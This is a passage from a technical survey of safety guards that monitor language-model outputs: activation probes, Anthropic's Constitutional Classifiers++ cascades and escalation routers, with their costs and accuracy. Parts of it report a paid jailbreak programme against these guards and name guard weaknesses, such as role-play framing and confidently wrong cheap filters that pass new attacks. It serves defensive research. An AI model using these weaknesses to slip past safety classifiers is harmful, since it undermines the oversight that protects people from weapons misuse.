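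| Harmless reply, average | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −4 |
| Harmful reply, score | −4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful reply, average | −4 | −2.25 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 3 |

Without averaging, the guard would stop the harmless reply at token 4, where it estimates the probability of harm at 0.99. The averaged score never rises above −1.75, a probability of 0.15, so the guard raises no false alarm. But averaging also delays detection. In the harmful reply, the average passes 0 only at token 7, two tokens after the harm begins. With the same scores and a window of 16, the flag would come nine tokens late.

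Cunningham and colleagues got their best results with a window of about 16 tokens. When the probe is in use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running average. The server then stores one number per reply instead of the last 16 scores.

The other change puts more weight on some tokens than on others when the training program computes the loss:

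loss = Σ v_t × CE(c, σ(z̄_t))

v_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

CE is the same cross-entropy as in the distillation loss, and c is the label of the whole exchange. The weights v_t add up to 1 and are largest on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The setting τ, which was 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on those tokens.

A harmful reply might have just two positions, a harmless opening with an averaged score of −4 and a later passage with a score of 3. With equal weights the loss would be about 2.0, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the probe to score the opening as harmful. The weighted loss is only 0.05, because the opening gets a weight of 0.001. If the reply were harmless and had the same two scores, the later passage would be a false alarm and get almost all the weight, so weighting would double the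 loss from 1.5 to 3.0. The weighted loss therefore allows low scores before the harmful part of a reply, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. They set each guard's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than a separate guard about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as one built from Haiku 4.5. Each of the two training changes helped on its own, and using both helped most. Reading fewer layers made the probe worse. Soft labels from a larger guard worked about as well as yes/no labels, which fits the weak evidence that soft scores help in distillation.

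The attacks came from a fixed collection, so nobody was adapting to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate guards did. In Anthropic's production system, the probe screens all traffic, but a separate guard helps decide the suspicious cases.

### Larger classifiers on the same activations

A linear probe has no memory apart from its running average, and it applies the same weights to every token. Several designs use more computation to relax one or both of these limits.

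The lightest approach adds an output head to the watched model. In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) put a safety classifier beside the model's output layer, where it reads the last layer's activations. They trained it on labels for both single tokens and whole sentences. They report that it adds less than a millisecond, runs about 300 times faster than guards that are language models, and has 99% fewer parameters than Llama Guard. Those comparisons show how much time and how many parameters the head saves over a separate guard, but not whether it beats a plain linear probe.

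Kelp, published at ICML 2026 as PlugGuard, adds memory by keeping a running state that changes with each token, so evidence can build up over a reply. It learns from labels on complete replies, and its training includes a hand-designed assumption about how risk develops from one token to the next.

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also lets the guard choose which layers to read. At each token, a small router network scores every layer of the watched model and selects four. One recurrent network combines the activations from those four layers, from lowest to highest. A second recurrent network carries the result from token to token through the reply, and the first network's output controls how quickly the second's state changes. The watched model still runs all of its layers, so the router does not reduce that model's computation. The added networks have 15.6 million parameters.

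ADTGuard's training also tries to work out where the harm begins. In the first pass over the data, every token of a harmful reply has the target 1. After that, the program looks at where the guard's own risk score rose during the previous pass:

target_t = β + (1 − β) × c_t

Here c_t is the share of the total rise that had happened by token t, and β falls from 1 to 0 over the first four passes. If 80% of the rise had happened by token 50 and β is 0.25, the target at that token is 0.85. No person or teacher model has to mark the harmful passage.

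This training matters much more than the choice of layers. Wei and colleagues added parts to a simple classifier one at a time and measured the F1 for streamed replies, where a flag at any token counts. The router raised F1 from 86.05 to 86.09, the recurrent networks to 87.51, and the new targets to 93.58. The full design flagged 137 safe replies and missed 10 unsafe ones when the target was fixed at 1 throughout, compared with 38 and 31 with the changing targets. These figures come from one dataset and one training run per version, but a six-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

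Wei and colleagues also retrained Kelp on the same watched models. Averaged over five datasets, ADTGuard's F1 for streamed replies was 17.7 points higher than Kelp's on Qwen3-8B, but only 4.1 higher on Llama 3.1 8B and 6.1 on Gemma 7B. The Qwen result probably exaggerates the difference, because Kelp scored 49.8 on AEGIS2.0 with Qwen and about 82 with either of the other models, which suggests that something went wrong in training. Separate guards with 4 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data, came closer to ADTGuard, which beat the best of them by 0.6 to 5.1 points on four datasets and scored 4.4 lower on the fifth.

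ADTGuard adds 2.33 milliseconds per token on Qwen3-8B. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token reply, a request takes 21.71 seconds instead of 19.32, or 12.36% longer. The guard's added computation is too small to explain this delay. Even if the guard used each of its parameters four times per token, once for each selected layer, it would add less than 1% to the watched model's operations.

### Running part of the watched model a second time

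Some guards reuse the watched model's layers as well as its activations. *Speculative Probing* uses the small draft head that many recent models include for speculative decoding. The head predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one. The head is typically a single layer that takes the main model's activations as input and keeps its own cache of the text so far.

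*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) turns this head into a classifier without changing its parameters. The method feeds the head a learned vector in place of the next token, a soft prompt like the one Alfarra and colleagues used, and a linear classifier reads the head's output. The guard can repeat this step with more vectors, up to five in the experiments. With one vector, a guard for a 9-billion-parameter model needs only about 8,200 trained numbers. The extra entries go into temporary memory that the server discards, so unlike Alfarra's soft prompt they can't affect the reply.

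Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 prompts in several languages and tested it on another 500 from the same dataset, half of them unsafe. On Qwen3.5-27B, the version with five vectors was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% for a small network reading only the last token's activations. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a separate guard, got 74.5% and Llama Guard 3 got 67.3%. Neither of these two guards had trained on this dataset, so the comparison favours the probes. With 500 test prompts, a gap of three or four points could also be chance.

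On Qwen3.5-9B, speculative probing with two vectors worked better on new data than MultiMax, a heavier probe that scores every token and keeps the highest scores. MultiMax was more accurate on the original dataset, but when Zhang and colleagues moved both methods to WildGuardMix without retraining, its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, while speculative probing got 79.0%. They estimate that each further classifier would add less than 1% to the computation, but they give formulas rather than measured times. They classified prompts and complete texts, so it is unclear how well the method would stop a reply partway through.

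*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) presents ToRA, a guard that runs half of the watched model again at every token. ToRA is meant for an assistant on a user's own computer, which serves one person at a time. During decode, the processor has to fetch each parameter for the watched model anyway, so using it for the guard too adds little time.

ToRA shares the computation of the watched model's first 14 layers and then branches off. In the other 14, it uses the same parameters with small trained corrections:

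y = W x + s B (A x)

W is one of the watched model's own matrices, A and B are narrow trained matrices, and s is a scaling factor. The corrections and the final classifier have 2.43 million parameters in total. The guard reads information about earlier tokens from the watched model's cache, so it doesn't store its own. Zibakhsh and colleagues found that sharing the cache didn't reduce accuracy compared with a version that kept its own.

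ToRA was timed against two alternatives on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, with each guard's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe replies in a calibration set.

| Guard | Unsafe replies caught | Added time per token | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe, a probe on three layers | 71.8% | 1.6% | 6 MiB |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 3.5% | 9 MiB |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard of the same size | 84.7% | 85.9% | 2,049 MiB |

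ToRA catches nearly as many unsafe replies as the separate guard while adding a small fraction of the time that guard adds. The three guards had different training data, so Zibakhsh and colleagues also trained their own probe on ToRA's data. Its F1 on complete replies was 72.5, compared with 81.5 for ToRA. Running the adapted layers therefore seems to reveal signs of harm that a small classifier misses in the original activations.

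Labels within the reply were again essential. ToRA trained on 128 positions in each reply, with a separate guard marking where the harm began. When trained without those positions, it caught only 19.9% of unsafe replies as they streamed, but its F1 on complete replies was about the same, so testing only on complete replies would have missed the failure.

ToRA adds 41% to the arithmetic at a context of about 4,000 tokens, but only 3.5% to the time at 2,000. ADTGuard adds a larger percentage to the time than to the arithmetic. Much of ToRA's saving comes from custom software that fetches each shared parameter once and applies it to both computations. Running the guard separately would add about 51% to the time, and ordinary batching would add 15% to 21%. Zibakhsh and colleagues warn that the advantage may shrink on a server that batches many users' requests, where the processor has less idle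 capacity.

### PGuard, a probe built for busy servers

Lin, Wu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026), in *PGuard*, started from the software that serves many users at once. Their guard reads three layers of the watched model and combines them with weights that it recalculates at each token. It comes in three versions. The stateless version classifies each token's combined activations alone. A second version keeps moving averages of the activations:

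m_t = α h_t + (1 − α) m_(t−1), with α = 1 − e^(−1/λ)

Here h_t represents the activations of one layer, m_t is the average, and λ sets how long each token influences the average. With λ = 10, each new token contributes about 10%, and its influence falls to 37% of its initial value after ten more tokens. PGuard keeps several averages with different values of λ and uses attention to combine them with the current token. The third version uses a GRU, a recurrent network that learns how much of its old state to keep. In all three versions, classifiers turn the result into probabilities for 29 risk categories, each with its own threshold.

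Memory helps most with replies. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average F1 on replies was 0.795 for the stateless version, 0.833 with moving averages and 0.860 with the recurrent network.

PGuard can also update its state at every token but compute a score only at selected positions. If the check interval is 10, the score at token 30 takes into account all the text since token 20. The server skips nine out of ten scoring steps, and the next check comes at most nine tokens after harmful text appears. Lin and colleagues consider that delay short enough because risk usually develops over phrases and passages. When they replayed unsafe replies with a score at every token, 86.3% of those that PGuard caught crossed the threshold in the first tenth of the reply.

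They used an interval of 10 for their F1 results but did not publish the same results for an interval of 1, so the loss from sampling is unknown. Another of their measurements gives a rough limit. In the versions with moving averages, over 95% of the texts that PGuard flagged on the S-Eval test set had at least 20 consecutive tokens scoring above 0.5. At an interval of 10, a run that long must include a checked token, so sampling would lose fewer than 5% of those flags. At an interval of 50, the same reasoning guarantees that sampling would keep about 93% of the flags in the versions with moving averages, but only 60% to 69% in the stateless versions. These figures come from one test set and a single threshold of 0.5, whereas PGuard in use has a different threshold for each category. Still, they suggest that a guard whose score stays high can check less often.

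#### Serving cost and accuracy

Lin and colleagues report that, on a fully loaded server, serving the watched model with PGuard costs 1.036 times as much as serving it without a guard. Using a second large model as the guard raises the cost to as much as 2.7 times the unguarded cost. The gap would probably be smaller with a larger watched model.

At the 1.036 figure, PGuard's average F1 over prompts and replies is 0.848, compared with 0.840 for the separate guard Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. The paper emphasises this comparison, but its tables also include another separate guard, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which averages 0.857. PGuard also raises more false alarms on harmless text that looks dangerous. The recurrent version on Qwen3.5-9B flagged 13.7% of such prompts and 4.4% of such replies, compared with 7.5% and 0.5% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On more ordinary conversations, it flagged fewer prompts than Qwen3Guard-Stream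 (3.8% against 5.2%) but more replies (2.5% against 1.0%). PGuard takes far less compute than a separate guard and is roughly as accurate by F1, but an operator who cares most about false alarms on replies might still prefer Qwen3Guard-Stream.

#### Overhead that does not come from arithmetic

The stateless guard for Qwen3.5-9B takes up 0.06 gigabytes, or roughly 30 million parameters at two bytes each. It should add about 0.4% to the arithmetic by the usual formula, but a first, unoptimized version reduced the server's output by 2.42%.

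Lin and colleagues traced the rest to how the guard's steps fit into the server's work. A graphics processor needs a separate instruction to start each operation, and starting a very small operation can take longer than the calculation itself. PGuard's nine classifiers originally needed 18 matrix multiplications, which the team merged into two. The server also has to copy each score from the graphics processor to the main processor. Waiting for each copy to finish would delay the watched model, so the team ran the copying in the background.

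Skipping a score required a change to the serving software. To save time, the software records all the operations for one token, including the guard's scoring step, and replays the whole recording for the next token. Lin and colleagues split the recording in two, so that the server replays the watched model and the state update at every token but replays the scoring part only when a check is due. The table gives the loss of output on Qwen3.5-9B as they added these changes.

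| Version | No optimization | All changes except skipped scores | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 2.42% | 1.62% | 1.21% |
| Moving averages | 4.62% | 4.18% | 1.99% |
| Recurrent network | 3.30% | 1.16% | 0.90% |

Skipping scores more than halved the remaining loss for the version with moving averages. For the recurrent version, most of the gain came from background copying rather than from running fewer checks. Background copying cut the loss from 2.94% to 1.16% without removing any arithmetic.

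The smaller differences are unreliable. In another test with the same load and text lengths, the recurrent version lost 1.48% instead of 0.90%. In one test of the stateless version on a 35-billion-parameter model, adding the guard appeared to make the server 0.9% faster, which must be measurement error. The results suggest an overhead of one to three per cent.

#### Adding a second guard

Lin and colleagues also tried sending what PGuard flagged to YuFeng-XGuard for a second check. On a set of jailbreak prompts and their replies, precision rose from 95.16% to 98.33% and F1 from 95.16 to 96.72. Recall stayed at 95.16%, because the second guard never receives the cases PGuard misses.

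The gain may come from very few examples. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 40 unsafe prompts and 22 unsafe replies, or a multiple of those counts. If the test had exactly 40 and 22, the second guard removed two of three false alarms and changed nothing else.

On Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, PGuard flagged 0.215% of replies, and the second guard reduced this to 0.056%, or 16 replies. The second guard would therefore have very few replies to check. It would have more in real conversations, since the PGuard versions for 8- and 9-billion-parameter models flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of the replies in WildChat.

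### Access, retraining and incomparable timings

An operator needs access to the watched model's internals and control of the software that runs it to read activations. A company that buys another firm's model through an ordinary text interface has neither, and must use a guard that reads text. Installing the guard can take work even for an operator that has the weights. PGuard runs inside SGLang, a widely used serving program, and its developers are still adapting it to vLLM, another such program. Speculative probing also needs a draft head. In the experiments it did worse on MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose head was added after the main training, than on the Qwen models, whose heads were trained from the start. The main models also differ, so the head may not be the cause.

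A text guard can move from one watched model to another, but a probe only works on activations from the model it was trained on. For each new watched model, Lin and colleagues choose the layers again, retrain PGuard and set new thresholds, even when the new model belongs to the same family. Wei and colleagues trained a separate ADTGuard for every combination of watched model and dataset. This training takes little compute compared with training a language model, but an operator who often replaces the watched model has to repeat it and test the result each time.

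A probe can also detect a harm only if the watched model represents it in a form the probe can read. Lin and colleagues suggest that elaborate role-play and fictional framing might get past PGuard for this reason. Their jailbreak tests used fixed prompts, so they don't measure how well PGuard would resist someone who keeps changing the attack.

The published timings are again no guide to which design is fastest.

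| Guard | Watched model | Processor | Requests at once | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADTGuard | Qwen3-8B | Nvidia A800 | 1 | 2.33 ms per token, 12.4% more time |
| ToRA | Qwen3-0.6B | Nvidia RTX A6000 | 1 | about 0.1 ms per token, 3.5% more time |
| PGuard, recurrent | Qwen3.5-9B | L20Z | 8 | 1.3% to 1.6% less output |

Percentage overheads are also hard to compare because they depend on the watched model's speed. ToRA's small watched model takes about 3 milliseconds to write a token, and ADTGuard's takes about 19. ADTGuard adds 2.33 milliseconds per token, which is a 12% overhead on its own watched model but would be 78% on ToRA's. PGuard's figure measures the output of a server handling several requests, so some of the guard's work may overlap with other work, an overlap that a test with one request can't show.

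## Which exchanges need the expensive guard?

A probe such as PGuard can screen every exchange with little compute, and a larger guard can then judge the few it flags. This arrangement is called a cascade, and the share of traffic that reaches the larger guard is its escalation rate.

### Cost, recall and false alarms in a cascade

The cheap guard processes every exchange, and the expensive guard processes a share e of them. If a check costs c1 with the cheap guard and c2 with the expensive one, the average cost per exchange is

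cost = c1 + e × c2

Suppose the cheap guard costs a third as much as the expensive one and escalates 10% of traffic. The cascade then costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the expensive guard on everything, and the cheap guard accounts for 77% of that. Escalating less traffic could lower the total only to 0.33, while making the cheap guard cheaper could lower it to nearly 0.10. A cascade saves money only if the cheap guard costs less than (1 − e) times as much as the expensive one, where e is the fraction of traffic escalated.

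Recall follows a different rule. If the operator refuses an exchange only when both guards flag it, then

recall = R1 × R2

where R1 is the share of unsafe exchanges that the cheap guard escalates, and R2 is the share of those that the expensive guard then flags. Take 100 unsafe exchanges, of which the expensive guard would flag 90 if it judged them all. If the cheap guard escalates 95, the cascade catches between 85 and 90. It catches 90 if the expensive guard would have missed the other five anyway, and 85 if it would have caught all five. No improvement to the expensive guard can bring those five back.

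The cheap guard can raise many false alarms because it sends flagged exchanges to the expensive guard instead of refusing them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 exchanges are unsafe and the cheap guard flags 10% of the safe ones. On its own, it would refuse 9,990 safe exchanges. In a cascade, only the expensive guard refuses exchanges, so if it flags 0.1% of safe ones, at most about 100 are wrongly refused. The other false alarms lead only to a second check. The operator can therefore set the cheap guard's threshold low enough to escalate nearly every unsafe exchange. Because almost all the traffic is safe, the escalation rate is close to the cheap guard's false-positive rate.

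A first stage can check for a topic instead of harm. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first guard in OpenAI's system for GPT-5 only determines whether an exchange is about biology. That guard would escalate a homework question about cells, and the next guard should approve it.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues published Constitutional Classifiers++ in January 2026 and then at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They developed it in three steps and paid outsiders to attack the older system and each new version.

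#### One guard for the whole exchange

The older system had separate guards for the prompt and the reply. The reply guard never received the prompt, so it could miss a harmful reply whose meaning depended on the prompt, and attackers exploited this. Getting past the guards often made the model's answers worse. Two attack methods lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other, so a successful attacker might have received a poor answer. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gap between those two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

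They replaced both guards with an exchange classifier, a single guard that judges the prompt first and then the prompt and the growing reply together. It reads the reply in batches of tokens. They used the existing prompt guard, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, without further training. It is larger than the model that had checked replies, so the computation required rose by 50%.

#### A small guard before the large one

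To reduce the cost, the team trained two new exchange classifiers and put them in a cascade. The large one is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the small one is an internal Anthropic model at about a third of the size and cost. The team set the large classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations on its own. They set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal tests, and it escalated about 10% of traffic to the large one.

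With these proportions, the formula gives the small guard 77% of the computation, and the paper reports the same share. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but much of that reduction came from a newer model and more efficient serving. With those changes, the Haiku 4.5 guard running alone on all traffic used a third as much computation as its predecessor. The cascade therefore accounts for a factor of 5.4 / 3 = 1.8, whereas the formula predicts 2.3.

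#### A probe before the large guard

The first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, so the team replaced the small guard with a linear probe on the activations of the watched model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe adds almost no computation and escalated 5.5% of traffic. By the formula, computation falls from 0.433 × c2 to 0.055 × c2, a factor of 7.9, which is close to the reported factor of roughly 8. The final system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier.

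| System | Computation relative to the older guards | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of guards | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then large guard | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large guard | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The costs of both cascades fit the formula if the Haiku 4.5 guard alone costs about 64% as much as the older pair. The guard would then be 2.3 times cheaper than the first exchange classifier, not 3 times. The published figures are rounded, and the difference is small compared with a 40-fold saving, but the cascade may account for more of that saving than the paper attributes to it.

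The table compares the guards with one another. Anthropic estimates that using the final system to guard Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. This is consistent with the 23.7% overhead of the first Constitutional Classifiers, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 2025 and January 2026. The system ran in shadow mode, scoring the traffic without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% of the first Constitutional Classifiers. The improvement is much smaller against their own version of the older guards, which refused 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. These rates come from different periods and different watched models, so the small differences may not mean much.

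#### Why the probe also has a say in the final verdict

When the probe escalates an exchange, the final system doesn't leave the decision to the large guard alone. It combines their scores before the sigmoid function turns them into probabilities:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_guard

Suppose the probe's score is 4 and the large guard's score is −3. The large guard's score alone gives a 0.05 probability of harm, but the combined score is 0.85, which gives a probability of 0.70. The system can therefore catch an exchange that the large guard would have passed. It still misses any unsafe exchange that the probe doesn't escalate.

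The combination helps because the probe and the large guard make different mistakes. On the fixed collection of about 7,000 attack exchanges, their scores agreed less closely than those of the two text guards. Combining the probe with the large guard let through fewer attacks than using either alone, and fewer than combining the two text guards. The researchers chose the weights for the combination on the same data they tested on, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

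On that collection, the combination could do better than the large guard alone with a hundredth of the computation, which implies escalating only about 1% of exchanges. In production, the measured rate was 5.5%, which reduces computation about 18-fold compared with running the large guard on every exchange.

### What paid attackers found

Participants in the attack programme received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight. Language models graded each answer against a list of points. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the eight questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards gives.

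| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of guards | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Small guard, then large guard | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe, then probe and large guard | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The last column gives the range of true rates consistent with each count, assuming vulnerabilities turned up independently and at a constant rate. All four ranges overlap. At the older guards' rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

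Pooling the newer systems gives a slightly clearer result. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large in favour of the newer systems would arise by chance about 5% of the time, so judging the whole exchange probably makes a guard harder to beat. The counts are far too small to rank the newer systems, though. The exchange classifier and the first cascade had equal rates, but this doesn't establish that the cascade didn't reduce safety, because its true rate could easily be twice as high or half as high.

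These intervals understate the uncertainty. One attacker may send thousands of queries while developing a single method, so the queries are not independent. The watched model also changed. It was Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older guards, Claude Opus 4 with the exchange classifier and the first cascade, and then Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Before testing the first cascade, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. They paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. They gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria and let them send queries without using up credits. Better guidance probably made successful attacks more likely, but free queries may have increased the number of attempts and so lowered the success rate per query. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

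The newer cascades look less impressive when measured by how many hours it took to find their vulnerabilities. The only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, by the attacker's own account. High-risk vulnerabilities in the first cascade took 33 hours on average, and the only one found in the final system took 30. The four universal jailbreaks of the older guards took 27 hours on average. With so few cases, these times are as uncertain as the rates.

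No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of either cascade, and the final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of the first cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. So the absence of universal jailbreaks in a bounty programme is weak evidence that a system can resist skilled attackers with more resources. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but they report no separate result for outside experts against the final system.

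### Training a router to pick the hard cases

Anthropic's cascades escalate exchanges that look harmful. An operator can instead escalate exchanges that the small guard is likely to get wrong, whether by missing an attack or raising a false alarm. The small guard's verdict is then final for all other exchanges, including those it refuses.

A common method is to escalate an exchange to the large guard when the small guard's confidence is low, meaning its score is near 0.5, and otherwise accept the small guard's verdict. But some exchanges are hard for both guards, and escalating those doesn't help. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network, called a router, to find the exchanges where the large guard would do better.

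To make the training data, they ran both guards on examples with known labels and compared the verdicts:

| Small guard's verdict | Large guard's verdict | Router's training label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0, keep the small guard |
| Correct | Wrong | 0, keep the small guard |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0, keep the small guard |
| Wrong | Correct | 1, use the large guard |

A perfect router would save a lot of computation. On the WildGuardMix test set, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.670 with 1 billion parameters and 0.705 with 8 billion. Perfect routing between the two would raise F1 to 0.810 and run the large guard on only 5.09% of the examples. It would beat the large guard alone because it keeps the small guard's correct verdicts where the large one is wrong. No real router can do this reliably, since it requires the right answer in advance.

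The router's input is the small guard's activations at the last token. The small guard has already computed these to classify the exchange, so routing adds very little computation. When the researchers used activations from a separate encoder instead, the router fitted its training data but did badly on new examples. They had few examples with the label 1, so they used a language model to write seven paraphrases of each training example and balanced the two labels during training.

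Lee and colleagues compared the router with a confidence rule that escalates an exchange when the entropy of the small guard's verdict exceeds 0.5 bits, which means the guard's probability of harm is between about 0.11 and 0.89. They measured routing F1, the F1 score for picking out the cases labelled 1. Averaged over six test sets, the router scored 0.496 and the confidence rule 0.347. Three standard methods for correcting a model's confidence lowered the rule's score to between 0.17 and 0.29. With Granite Guardian as the large guard, the router scored 0.527 and the confidence rule 0.365.

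The router did worse than the confidence rule on one test set, OpenAI Moderation, with either large guard. A routing F1 of about 0.5 also means many routing errors. If half of the router's escalations were useful, for example, it would find only about half of the cases that needed the large guard. Still, with the larger Llama Guard as the second guard, the cascade's F1 on safety was close to that of the large guard alone, and the router added less waiting time than any of the confidence rules.

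The paper also derives a limit on how much routing mistakes can cost:

loss of the cascade ≤ loss with perfect routing + M × √(share of wrong routing decisions)

Here loss is the average cross-entropy of the verdicts, and M measures how far apart the two guards' losses typically are. If the guards give similar scores, M is small and routing mistakes matter little. Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed gap requires cutting routing mistakes to a quarter.

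The router has no information about how the large guard would classify a given exchange. When Lee and colleagues added the large guard's activations to the router's input, routing improved, but the system became slower than running the large guard on every exchange. The router may also make poor routing decisions if its training examples don't cover the borderline cases that arise in use.

### When the cheap guard is confidently wrong

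Escalating an exchange only when the cheap guard has low confidence fails if that guard gives a wrong verdict with high confidence. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this confident miscalibration in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* They found it in GuardChain, their three-stage cascade for screening prompts.

GuardChain first checks each prompt against a list of text patterns, which catches known signs of an attack in under a millisecond. Prompts that the list doesn't settle go to LightGBM, a collection of decision trees that runs on an ordinary CPU and scores each prompt mainly by its words and short runs of characters. GuardChain blocks a prompt if the score is above 0.65 and allows it if the score is below 0.35. Prompts with scores in between go to Mamba-130M, a neural network with 130 million parameters that runs on a graphics processor.

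The researchers combined nine public collections into 43,523 prompts, 55% of which are attacks. For the "familiar" test, they split all the prompts at random into training and test sets. For the "obfuscated" test, they altered characters in those prompts. For the "new" test, they trained LightGBM on four collections and tested it on attacks from the other five.

| Test | F1, LightGBM alone | F1, Mamba alone | F1, GuardChain | Share reaching Mamba |
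|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.968 | 0.960 | 0.911 | 1.9% |
| Obfuscated | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.942 | 3.8% |
| New | 0.412 | 0.981 | 0.573 | 20.3% |

F1 is a poor measure on the new test because the test has 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 0.985. The pattern list and LightGBM together caught 889 attacks, or 28%. Escalating prompts to Mamba caught another 397, bringing the total to 40%. The other 1,910 attacks got through, although Mamba catches 97.5% of attacks when it judges every prompt.

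Since Mamba misses so few, LightGBM must have given nearly all of those 1,910 attacks a score below 0.35, so that they never reached Mamba. (The paper says that 2,307 attacks bypassed escalation in this way, but that figure includes the 397 that Mamba caught, which GuardChain must have escalated.)

LightGBM's score rises when a prompt contains words and character sequences that were common in its training attacks. An unfamiliar attack may contain few of them and get a low score, as a harmless prompt does. A low score shows only that the familiar signs are missing, but GuardChain treats it as strong evidence that the prompt is safe. Anthropic's first cascade could have a similar problem, because the researchers set its first threshold using attacks they had already collected.

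Widening the range of scores that GuardChain escalates helps only a little. Widening it from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of 0.5 raised F1 on the new test from 0.478 to 0.573 and changed F1 on the other two by at most 0.002. A range wide enough to include scores near zero would send almost everything to Mamba. This happened on a separate test for toxic language, where LightGBM's best threshold was 0.15 and GuardChain escalated 99.5% of examples. Majhi and colleagues suggest that operators who expect many new attacks could send prompts to Mamba before accepting a confident verdict, but that gives up much of the saving.

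GuardChain also did worse on familiar prompts than either of its models alone. Its F1 of 0.911 implies roughly three times as many errors as LightGBM made alone. The pattern list is the likely cause, because F1 was already 0.909 with just the pattern list and LightGBM. The list decides about 18% of familiar prompts, and it may be blocking harmless ones that contain suspicious phrases.

The main argument for GuardChain is its price. The researchers estimate that a million requests cost $2.77 with LightGBM, $6.80 with Mamba and, on the new test, $3.58 with GuardChain. These estimates assume that each processor handles one request at a time. Batching would make Mamba cheaper, so the real difference could be smaller. GuardChain is slower than Mamba alone, taking 33 to 43 milliseconds per request instead of 24.

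Mamba's result may overstate how well it detects new attacks. All three tests used the same trained copy of Mamba, and its training data may have included some of the collections left out of LightGBM's. That could have raised its score considerably. Gemma-2B, another neural network in the study, had an F1 of 0.795 on the new test when trained without those collections and 0.997 when trained with them.

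### Escalation under a time limit

GuardChain is slower than Mamba because LightGBM takes 49 milliseconds on a familiar prompt, twice as long as Mamba. In the terms of the cost formula, c1 is larger than c2. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, builds the time limit into the choice of threshold. Let θ be the lowest confidence at which the cheap guard's verdict stands. Chen's method chooses θ on validation data to solve

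minimise: error rate + γ × share of prompts that are false alarms

subject to: T_cheap + e × (T_transfer + T_expensive) ≤ T_limit

The T values are average times, and T_transfer is the time it takes to pass a prompt to the other processor. The weight γ makes a false alarm count for more than a missed attack. The method sets a firm limit on the average time, but it penalizes false alarms without capping them.

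Chen tested the guard on Chinese prompts about law and compliance, where harmless questions often contain alarming words. The cheap guard uses word statistics and decision trees on a CPU, and the expensive one is an encoder with 322 million parameters that runs on a Huawei Ascend 910C, an AI accelerator. The encoder flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions before Chen trained it on this kind of prompt, and one afterwards.

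A test on 635 stored prompts shows the effect of the threshold:

| Threshold θ | Escalation rate | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 97.17% | 2.52% |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 97.32% | 2.52% |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 98.58% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 98.58% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 98.90% | 0.42% |

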